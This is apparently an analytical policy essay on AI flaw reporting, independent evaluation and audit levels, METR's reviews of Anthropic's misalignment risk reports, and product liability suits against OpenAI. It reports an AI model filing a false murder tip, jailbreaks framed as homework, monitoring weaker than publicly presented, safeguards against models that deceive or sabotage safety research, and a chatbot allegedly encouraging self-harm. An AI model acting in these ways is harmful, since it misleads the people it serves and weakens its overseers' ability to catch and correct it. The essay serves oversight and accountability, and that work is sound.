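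A 2025 proposal with 34 authors would have a Disclosure Coordination Center handle reports of flaws in AI systems. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by two of the 34, Longpre and Appel, describes the process. Whoever finds a flaw sends the center a standard report listing the system affected, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the report should include how often the bad answer appears. The center then forwards the report to everyone who may need to act, including data suppliers, developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public learns of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center sets the delay and can extend it if a fix takes longer.

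The tutoring company would learn of the homework weakness while the details were still confidential and could switch on the filter. Parents would learn of it perhaps three months later. An early public notice that named the type of danger but not the method would shorten their wait, but it might prompt attackers to look for the method. Under the proposal, developers would also promise not to sue good-faith researchers, since many terms of service forbid the probing that finds such flaws.

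The Fable 5 case began in the normal order, with Amazon promptly telling Anthropic about the flaw (Fortune, 2026). But on 11 June, two days after the model's release, Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, and he did that day. A coordination center could have checked the flaw and tried it on other models before the government acted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* also describes the lack of a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The company has begun to develop one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

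FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, is a prototype for part of the center's job. It asks for as few as six pieces of information and produces a report that the finder can send to many organisations at once. Of the 12 existing reporting systems the team had first surveyed, only three let people stay anonymous, and the longest form had 53 fields. One recipient of FLARE-AI reports, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, has long handled software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT's experts will review a report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure to the affected developers and vendors. They can also issue public notes to inform users.

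A shared store of reports of unfixed flaws would tempt thieves. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by not keeping the reports centrally, although the organisations that receive them still have copies.

TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* reports that on 10 October a new US federal task force told companies to immediately report agents that go out of control or face consequences. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip, and that the company had taken more than two months to tell the police. Even if a company reports a failure to the government immediately, someone still has to warn the deployers who use the same model.

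FLARE-AI could eventually deliver those warnings, but it launched as a demonstration. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) said in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations were receiving reports directly. The chemistry teacher could use FLARE-AI to write a good report, but would have to send most of the copies herself.

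## Who runs the tests and who checks the report

Deployers have to trust whoever measured a model's failure rate. NHTSA refused to let carmakers rate their own cars, but most of the figures in AI safety reports come from the developer selling the model. Outsiders can run some of the tests or check the developer's work.

### Four arrangements

| | The developer tests itself | The developer brings in an evaluator | A government body tests | An independently funded body tests |
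|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The developer | The evaluator, within the time and access it gets | The agency | The independent body |
| Who sees non-public information | The developer's staff | The evaluator, as far as the contract allows | The agency, which can add classified information | Often nobody, unless the developer agrees or a law compels it |
| Who pays | The developer | Usually the developer, sometimes donors | Taxpayers | Insurers, donors or a levy on the industry |
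| Who may publish | The developer | The evaluator, often only with the developer's approval | The agency, which may prefer secrecy | The independent body |
| How it tends to fail | It leaves out bad results | Too little time, or fear of losing a client | Too little money, or political pressure | It can test only what is on sale |

Developers are well placed to test their own models. They can examine a model before training ends, switch off its safeguards and correct a fault the same day. They also sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such finding, from the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026. For the eleven months to April 2026, the company did not run its bioweapon filters on contractors' chats. An outsider testing the public product would probably have found the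 filters working, so the public depended on Anthropic to find and disclose the gap.

Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to hide bad results, but the developer decides how long they can test. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio cut back its assessment to fit and then got only four, according to NPR. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. An evaluator that refuses such terms gets no access to the model, and the developer can release it anyway.

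Evaluators also face pressure when the developer they assess pays them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers said in a signed letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture appears to fail that condition because it has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses.

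METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has other ties to them. It has disclosed that it gets some of the computing power it uses on their products for free, that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise has probably crossed paths with the companies.

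In the United States, the government tests models through CAISI, a Commerce Department office to which developers can submit them before release. Its $15 million budget is less than a tenth of the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to invest in the Accenture partnership. Sexton and the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, both want Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year. More money would let it test more models, but developers would still decide whether to submit them. They might hesitate to share bad news with the Commerce Department because it also handles export controls, which the government used against Fable 5.

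### What separates an audit from a model test

A model test shows what one version of a model does under particular conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for a broader review, in which auditors with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against standards. They examine the company's models, its computing hardware and how its staff make decisions.

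An accurate model test can still give the wrong impression of a company. The tested product may be the best-behaved of many. Anthropic's public service, for example, behaved better than its contractors' chats. The company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the test. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a single chat may still do harm when software splits the work into many innocent-looking steps. A company may also protect its public service well but leave its stored models open to theft.

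Auditors need access to the AI system without leaking the developer's secrets, and the developer should not be able to study the auditors' questions. One approach is to run the tests inside protected hardware that hides each side's material from the other. OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems outside normal use. If it worked at full scale, it would also help rating schemes such as AILuminate, which now have to send their secret prompts to the developer's servers.

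### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers of an audit know how much to rely on it. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their dates for levels 3 and 4 depend on heavy investment starting soon.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | Rough cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system through its API, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | January 2026 or earlier |
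| 2, moderate | Months | Several systems, samples of logs, unredacted safety arguments and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Any model, system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus chips, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

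Suppose a developer says that its filter against biological weapons covers all its traffic, when in fact the filter skips the contractors' chats.

At level 1, auditors would send dangerous requests through the API to check that the filter blocks them, and would take the company's word for everything else. Such an audit can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, or a glaring gap between a company's policy and its documents, but not whether staff do what the documents say.

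At level 2, auditors would repeat some of the developer's own tests, read samples of its logs, interview engineers and confirm that the model they examine is the one in use. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it would expose the missing filter only if the auditors happened to examine the contractors' system. If the company ran twelve systems and the auditors picked three at random, the chance of that would be one in four. The auditors would also still be assuming that nobody was deliberately deceiving them.

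At level 3, auditors can inspect everything, and they monitor the company's systems continuously for years. They would see the contractors' traffic and notice that no filter ran on it. They would also track how the company uses its computing power, so a large secret training run would show up as unaccounted-for hours on its chips. Someone other than the company has to pay the auditors. A developer could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

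Level 4 is designed to catch a company or country that is trying hard to cheat. Auditors would inspect the hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers, and several independent teams would check the same facts. Governments would probably have to take part. Brundage and colleagues envision using this level, for example, to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. It could still miss a completely new method of evasion.

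The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Many of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, so they have a stake in the idea. The price is modest for the companies concerned. A $1 million audit would cost a developer at California's $500 million threshold 0.2% of its annual revenue. But CAISI's whole budget would cover at most 15 such audits a year.

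### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, with different amounts of access. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

In August Anthropic raised its estimate of another risk, catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons for the estimate. The models probably lack strong hidden abilities, and the misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little harm. Severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. If some misalignment remains, monitoring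 and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is not an outside check on whether Claude is misaligned.

METR researchers assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR says Anthropic's feedback changed none of its conclusions.

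They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Limited ability becomes a weaker reason as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

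The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The last step of Anthropic's argument relies on monitoring, so someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the argument. The reviewers could correct that impression without revealing the examples. But they could not tell whether the internal report was itself incomplete, because they ran no tests and had no other records to compare it with. In that respect they had less evidence than auditors at level 1.

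METR had much more access when it reviewed the same report's section on models that speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Alongside the review, METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown rivals how to go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but outsiders then have to trust METR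 as well as Anthropic.

Future reviews will have better terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. METR can dispute the redactions in public without revealing what they cover. SecureBio has less access and still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic chose both evaluators and set their levels of access, and no law requires it to keep either arrangement.

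METR has also tried assessing several developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from misaligned agents working inside the companies. Assessing developers together makes it harder for one to bargain for gentler treatment than its rivals get.

### Promises and legal duties

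In September 2026, six AI companies signed a pledge to have an outside auditor or evaluator help assess their safety practices, which is closer to an audit than to a model test. They also promised to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and values. President Trump unveiled the pledge after meeting company leaders, and it signalled that no government regulation would follow for now. The pledge is voluntary, and each company can still choose its own evaluator and negotiate how much that evaluator sees and publishes.

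Illinois is the first state to require an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that from 1 January 2028 a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that qualifies later has 90 days from then to do so. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain each failure and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary and to send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

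The audit covers compliance with the law and the company's internal controls for achieving it. The law lets each developer write its own safety framework, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed a weak one. The law also requires auditors to use generally accepted standards, but AI evaluation has few. A yearly audit report will often arrive after the developer has released several more models. An audit could still catch failures that no model test would, such as a company skipping its own approval process before a launch. The largest penalty for a first missed audit is $1 million, about the price of a level 2 audit.

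Under the FRONTIER Act, government-licensed private verifiers would judge whether developers adequately reduce catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to write one testing method into law. Competing verifiers could keep improving their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work was unreliable. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make developers close gaps early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

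Sexton objects that verifiers paid by developers could become rubber stamps. Competition may make this worse, because a developer can pick the most lenient verifier. As an invented example, suppose a verifier earns $1 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. If a critical report carries a 30% chance of losing the contract, the expected loss is $1.5 million. If a lenient report carries a 1% chance that the government finds out and revokes a licence worth $20 million, the expected loss is only $200,000. The lenient report would carry the larger expected loss only if the chance of discovery rose above 7.5%. Because catastrophes are rare, a lenient verifier could go for years without one exposing its work.

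The government could raise that chance by repeating a sample of audits itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. A regulator could also assign verifiers to developers and pay them from a common fund. Developers could then no longer dismiss a verifier for a critical report, which would remove most of the $1.5 million expected loss. Assignment would reduce the competition that Fathom wants, but verifiers could still compete for licences and assignments by doing better work.

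### A crash-test institute for AI

In 2023, Frazier proposed a different way to make testing independent, through an AI Benchmarking Consortium modeled on the IIHS, the car insurers' crash-test institute. It would keep developing new tests, monitor how AI affects society and publish results that the public and regulators could use. Frazier thought it would be easier to set up than a regulator because it would have no power to block a model.

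He draws three lessons from the car institute. It changes its tests as cars change. It employs specialists who have built up knowledge over decades, whereas an AI consortium would have to outbid AI developers for specialists. And it has earned public trust by checking the industry's claims. When carmakers advertised their 1972 models as safer, the institute put them through the same tests as the previous year's cars and found that the 1972 models cost more to repair.

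The IIHS can buy a car from a dealer and learn nearly everything it needs by crashing it. An AI consortium could buy access to a released model, but not to an unreleased one or to a version without safeguards. It could test an open-weight model thoroughly, but it would need the developers' cooperation or a law that compels access to test other models as well.

Frazier suggests three ways to pay for the consortium. AI insurers could support it, if a market for AI insurance develops. The largest developers could endow a trust, as Meta did for the board that reviews its content decisions. Or the Federal Reserve could fund it, as it funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so that Congress would not vote on the budget each year. A trust would leave the consortium less exposed to pressure from developers than yearly fees would, as long as the consortium never had to ask them for more money.

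Insurers are the closest match to the car model. Car insurers pay for injuries and repairs after a vast number of similar crashes, so safer cars save them money, and they can see from the claims which cars are safer. But some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that doesn't pay for the harm gains nothing from funding tests. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly, and to require frontier developers that sell to them to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI.

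Insurers that did cover AI would need many claims to tell a safer model from a riskier one. Suppose 1% of the businesses using one model make a claim in a year, compared with 0.5% for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of evidence, an insurer would need this many policyholders for each model:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

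A few large insurers might reach that number by pooling their records. But they would need a full year of claims, and developers often replace a model within months, whereas a car stays on the road for a decade or more. Insurers could still learn how claims vary with the kind of product and safeguard, which would help with common harms such as bad advice or leaked data. They have no claims to study for a catastrophe that has never happened. Insurers could therefore become good sponsors of tests for products like the reading tutor, but tests for the risks that worry governments most will probably need public money or a levy.

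### Using a published report

People with no special access can also check a developer by comparing what it promised with what it later published. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this in February 2026 after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the complaint. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

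SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so OpenAI was accused of breaking the law as well as a promise. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

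That defence has two weak points. First, OpenAI published the clarification with the model, so nobody could have known in advance that the narrower reading applied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him. Second, OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, which its internal safety group had reviewed. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

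The complaint required only a careful reading of the framework and the safety report, and OpenAI responded with a public explanation within days. But those documents were not enough to establish whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. An auditor at level 2 could have repeated the substitute tests and asked the staff involved when they had settled on the narrower reading. California's attorney general can investigate, but the office would not confirm or deny that it was doing so, and the complaint had produced no public finding when Nolan reported on it on 10 February.

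## Whether developers or users should carry the burden of safe use

Requiring developers to publish safety results can weaken their duty to make their models safe to use. A developer could report that its model gives dangerous help in 18% of long conversations framed as homework, sell the model unchanged, and leave an injured customer to bear the loss on the grounds that the figure was public.

### Reports that few people read

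The best-known critics of disclosure rules are two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that such rules rarely achieve their aim because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must pick the right facts, companies must state them clearly, and people must notice them, understand them and apply them to a decision they may face only once. Each new notice also leaves people with less attention for the others. They think lawmakers keep passing these rules because disclosure looks cheap and offends few people. They also think disclosure can crowd out rules that would protect people better.

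*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) found that only one or two of every thousand people who shopped for software online opened the licence agreement. More customers might open a safety report. But if a tenth did, half of those understood it, and half of those who understood it changed their choice as a result, the report would still affect only 2.5% of purchases.

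Supporters of publication reply that most customers don't need to read the report, because experts can read it for them, as the Midas Project did when it compared OpenAI's safety report with the company's framework. A state that buys software for a thousand schools can afford to hire someone to read it, and can refuse to sign until the developer fixes the problems they find. A developer that expects a bad result to become news may also fix the fault before anyone reads about it. Crash ratings seem to have worked largely by giving carmakers this incentive.

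The reply is convincing for some readers and some faults, but not for others. If a large buyer gets the developer to fix the model itself, small buyers benefit too, but they gain nothing if the developer only gives the large buyer a private filter. Fear of publicity also depends on journalists being able to compare results, and AI developers seldom publish results that can be compared. A parent whose child uses a free chatbot has no purchasing department and no contract to negotiate. Publishing test results is therefore a reasonable way to put pressure on developers, but a poor reason to release them from responsibility for their models.

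### Why the developer should carry it

Developers know the most about their models, and they can fix a fault once for everybody. Many owners never bring in a recalled car, but a developer that runs its model as an online service can change it for all its customers in a day. Developers can also fix an open-weight model for all its users before release.

Developers also profit from release. If other people bear the cost of any harm, the price of the service leaves out that cost, and the developer has a reason to launch sooner and test less than it would if it had to pay. This matters most for people who never chose the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack that a model helped to plan.

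*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites nuclear power as a precedent, since plant operators remain liable for harm caused by a third party if the operators failed to take adequate security measures. The paper concludes that AI companies should likewise keep clear responsibility for harm done with their systems, even when someone else misuses them. The comparison fits a stolen model well, but it fits misuse by ordinary customers less well, because nuclear plants do not sell their fuel to millions of people for their own use.

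### The cheapest way to avoid harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a judge, offered a way to choose between the parties that does not depend on blame. He argued that accident law should keep down the total cost of accidents and their prevention. It should therefore place the loss on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, since that party will then have a reason to do so.

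Take the homework weakness again, with invented costs. The developer could remove it by spending $2 million on further training. Alternatively, each of the 10,000 companies that build on the model could spend $5,000 on testing and filtering its own product:

10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million

The developer's fix saves $48 million, and it would be the cheaper option for any number of deployers above 400.

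Putting the burden in the wrong place can leave harm unprevented as well as waste money. If the weakness would cause $10 million of harm spread evenly across the 10,000 products, each deployer faces an expected loss of $1,000. No deployer that counts only its own costs will spend $5,000 to avoid that, so the full $10 million of harm occurs. If the developer were liable instead, it would spend $2 million to avoid paying $10 million.

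In principle, the deployers could pay for the fix themselves at $200 each. But they would have to find one another, agree on the shares and keep some of them from waiting for the rest to pay. They would also have to know that the weakness exists, which they could learn from a published report.

Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the rule in 1972 by asking which party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and then to act on that comparison. A deployer would fail this test if it could switch on a cheap filter but didn't know about the weakness. A developer would also fail if it could retrain its model but didn't know that a customer was using it to advise children.

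### What only deployers and users can do

Deployers know their products and users better than the developer of a general-purpose model can. A tutoring company, for example, can remove its chemistry lessons or send a worrying conversation to staff, which the model's developer cannot do.

With a small change to the example, deployers can prevent the harm more cheaply than the developer. Suppose the harm occurs only in products for children, which 40 of the 10,000 deployers make. Those 40 could protect their users for $5,000 each, or $200,000 in total. The developer's fix still costs $2 million, but the retrained model now also refuses some harmless questions. If that costs each of the other 9,960 deployers $300 in lost business, the developer's fix costs about $5 million in total, or 25 times as much. The 40 deployers also have ample reason to spend the $5,000, because the same $10 million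 of harm, spread over their products, comes to $250,000 each.

This answer depends on those 40 companies knowing about the weakness. If the developer kept it secret, the companies that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost had no chance to act, and it would be odd to make them pay for the harm.

Users should be responsible for some precautions. A lawyer can check whether a case cited by a chatbot exists, and no developer can do this for every court filing. If developers were liable for every error that a user could easily have caught, users would have less reason to check. This argument works for professionals, who know they should check, but it is much weaker for a child or someone in a mental health crisis.

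Responsibility for deliberate misuse is harder to assign. A person planning a murder is the most to blame, but a rule requiring users to take more care will not stop him. The developer may be the only party both able and willing to prevent the harm. However, a filter on questions about firearms also affects hunters, novelists and police trainers, and it achieves little if the same facts are easy to find online. The case for making developers responsible is strongest where a model provides something a web search would not, such as encouragement or a plan fitted to the person's situation.

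Heavy duties could also favour large companies. A $2 million safety programme costs 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% for a start-up with $10 million. Open-weight developers are in an even harder position because they cannot control downloaded copies or add the expected cost of claims to the price of something they give away. A university that saw even a 0.1% chance of a $1 billion claim would face an expected cost of $1 million, with no income from the model to cover it. It would probably not release the weights, and researchers and small companies would lose access.

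However, a harm is just as serious for the victim when the developer is small, and an open-weight developer still chooses when to release weights it cannot recall. A narrower duty would answer most of the objection by making the developer responsible for testing the model without safeguards before release and reporting the results honestly, but not for everything strangers later do with it.

### Dividing the burden by control

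Neither version of the example supports giving all the work to one party. A workable rule makes each party responsible for the things it controls and knows about, or should know about. For the reading tutor, it might divide the burden like this:

| What goes wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The developer knows about the homework weakness and tells nobody | The developer |
| The developer warns deployers and supplies a filter, and the tutoring company leaves it off | Mostly the tutoring company; the developer too, if the filter should have been on by default |
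| The company lets the tutor browse the web while it has access to pupils' records | The company |
| A teacher uses the tutor to diagnose dyslexia, despite a clear notice on the screen | The school, and the company if it knew teachers were doing this |
| A criminal removes the safeguards from an open-weight copy and uses it for fraud | The criminal; the developer only if it skipped or misreported the tests |

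Defaults matter in this scheme because they apply when nobody pays attention to the settings. If a developer ships a filter switched on, the deployer can still turn it off, but has to do so deliberately.

Developers and deployers often share control, so each can blame the other. A developer with more bargaining power can also use its contract to push losses onto deployers, however much control each has. And a deployer may be unable to pay. The company that sold Los Angeles schools their chatbot went bankrupt, so a rule that made only the deployer liable would have left an injured pupil with little. Some legal systems let the victim collect full damages from any responsible party, which must then recover the others' shares. The developer, which at least chose to do business with the deployer, then bears the risk that the deployer goes bankrupt.

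### Design, warnings and product law

American product liability law is mainly state law and distinguishes faults in a product's design from faults in its warnings. Courts use two main tests for a *design defect*. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and often require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. In a *failure to warn* claim, the injured person argues that the product needed better instructions or clearer notice of its risks.

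Legal guidance on how far a warning protects a product's maker has changed. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose summaries of the law many courts follow, wrote that a seller who gives a warning may reasonably assume that people will read and heed it. But in its 1998 summary, the institute wrote that warnings are no substitute for a reasonably safe design. Under this approach, a maker should remove a risk through design if it reasonably can, and use warnings for the risks that remain.

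Under the newer approach, neither a model card's warning that the model "may generate harmful content" nor a precise failure rate in a safety report would excuse a developer that could have fixed the homework weakness at modest cost. The report could still count as a useful warning to a deployer, which has engineers who can read it and a filter they can switch on.

Following the rest of the industry is not a complete defence either. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court found it unreasonable not to, because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo lost without it. They argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force for the same reason, since courts can use them to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

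The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who suffers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, but must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The family of a child harmed by the reading tutor could sue the tutoring company and, if a defect in the model made the tutor defective, also the developer. Neither company could exclude that liability by contract.

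Under the directive, a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe, and some foreseeable misuse, such as misuse by children, counts as part of normal use. The directive also makes test records more important, because a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

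A maker can usually defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Published safety reports would make this defence harder for all developers. If one developer reported that users could get past safeguards by presenting harmful requests as homework, its rivals would struggle to argue that they could not have discovered the same weakness.

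The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption protects a university better than a company that uses an open-weight model to sell other services. A business that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for it. The EU had planned a separate law on claims that an AI company was at fault, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025.

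The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has argued for a similar shift in ordinary software. In its "secure by design" guidance, first issued with foreign partners in April 2023, CISA asks software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security. A maker should not, for example, ship a product with a default password and blame the customer who forgets to change it. In 2024 CISA added a voluntary pledge, in which companies promised to make measurable progress on seven goals within a year.

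The policy never became a general legal duty, and it has lost some of its support in government. The two officials who led the work resigned in April 2025. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a government-wide rule requiring federal agencies' software suppliers to attest that they follow secure development practices, leaving each agency to decide what to ask for. American software makers therefore face more pressure from customers and lawsuits than from any secure-by-design requirement.

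### The cases against OpenAI

Courts are now considering many of these arguments in lawsuits about ChatGPT. The details below come mostly from complaints, which set out what the plaintiffs hope to prove.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet never stopped a conversation. It argues that a reasonable alternative design was feasible, because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI could answer that a request for song lyrics is much easier to recognise than a developing crisis, but that answer is weaker if its own system flagged his messages hundreds of times.

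OpenAI's reply in November 2025 put much of the responsibility on the user. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Its terms prohibited users from seeking advice about self-harm and told them not to rely on the output as their only source of truth. The company also disputed that ChatGPT had caused the death. According to Carrier Management (2025), OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it.

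The argument about causation depends on the full chat logs, which are sealed. The argument about the terms of service is weaker whatever the logs contain, because hardly anyone reads such terms, and a company that runs a system to detect self-harm plainly expects some users to raise the subject. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

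The case does not appear to have reached a verdict. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that California's courts have combined many private suits against OpenAI into one proceeding, and that more cases are expected to join it.

Florida filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, including negligence, design defect, failure to warn and deceptive practices, and also names the chief executive, Sam Altman. Its design claim uses both legal tests, alleging that ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to suggest self-harm or violence and that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits. The *Complaint* adds that OpenAI could have built the product without the harmful features and followed its own scientists' advice on testing. This alternative design is vague because the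 state names the result it wants without explaining how to achieve it.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI brought forward the 2024 launch of GPT-4o, the model Raine used, to beat a Google announcement by a day. It also alleges that OpenAI replaced months of safety testing with a one-week evaluation and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. If that is true, the launch date determined how much testing the model got, and a rule that only required a report by release day would not have lengthened the testing.

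OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary order that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI had by then paused training of its most capable models, saying it would resume only with additional safeguards. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, from late October, mentions the request but no ruling.

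Florida is asking a court to impose vetting on one company. OpenAI's spokesperson makes a fair point that policies should apply to the whole industry, since an order against one developer would not bind its rivals.

Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. This claim is simpler than design defect in one respect, because a court can compare what the company told customers with what it knew. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the suits as attacking both the marketing and a design that exposed children to risk.

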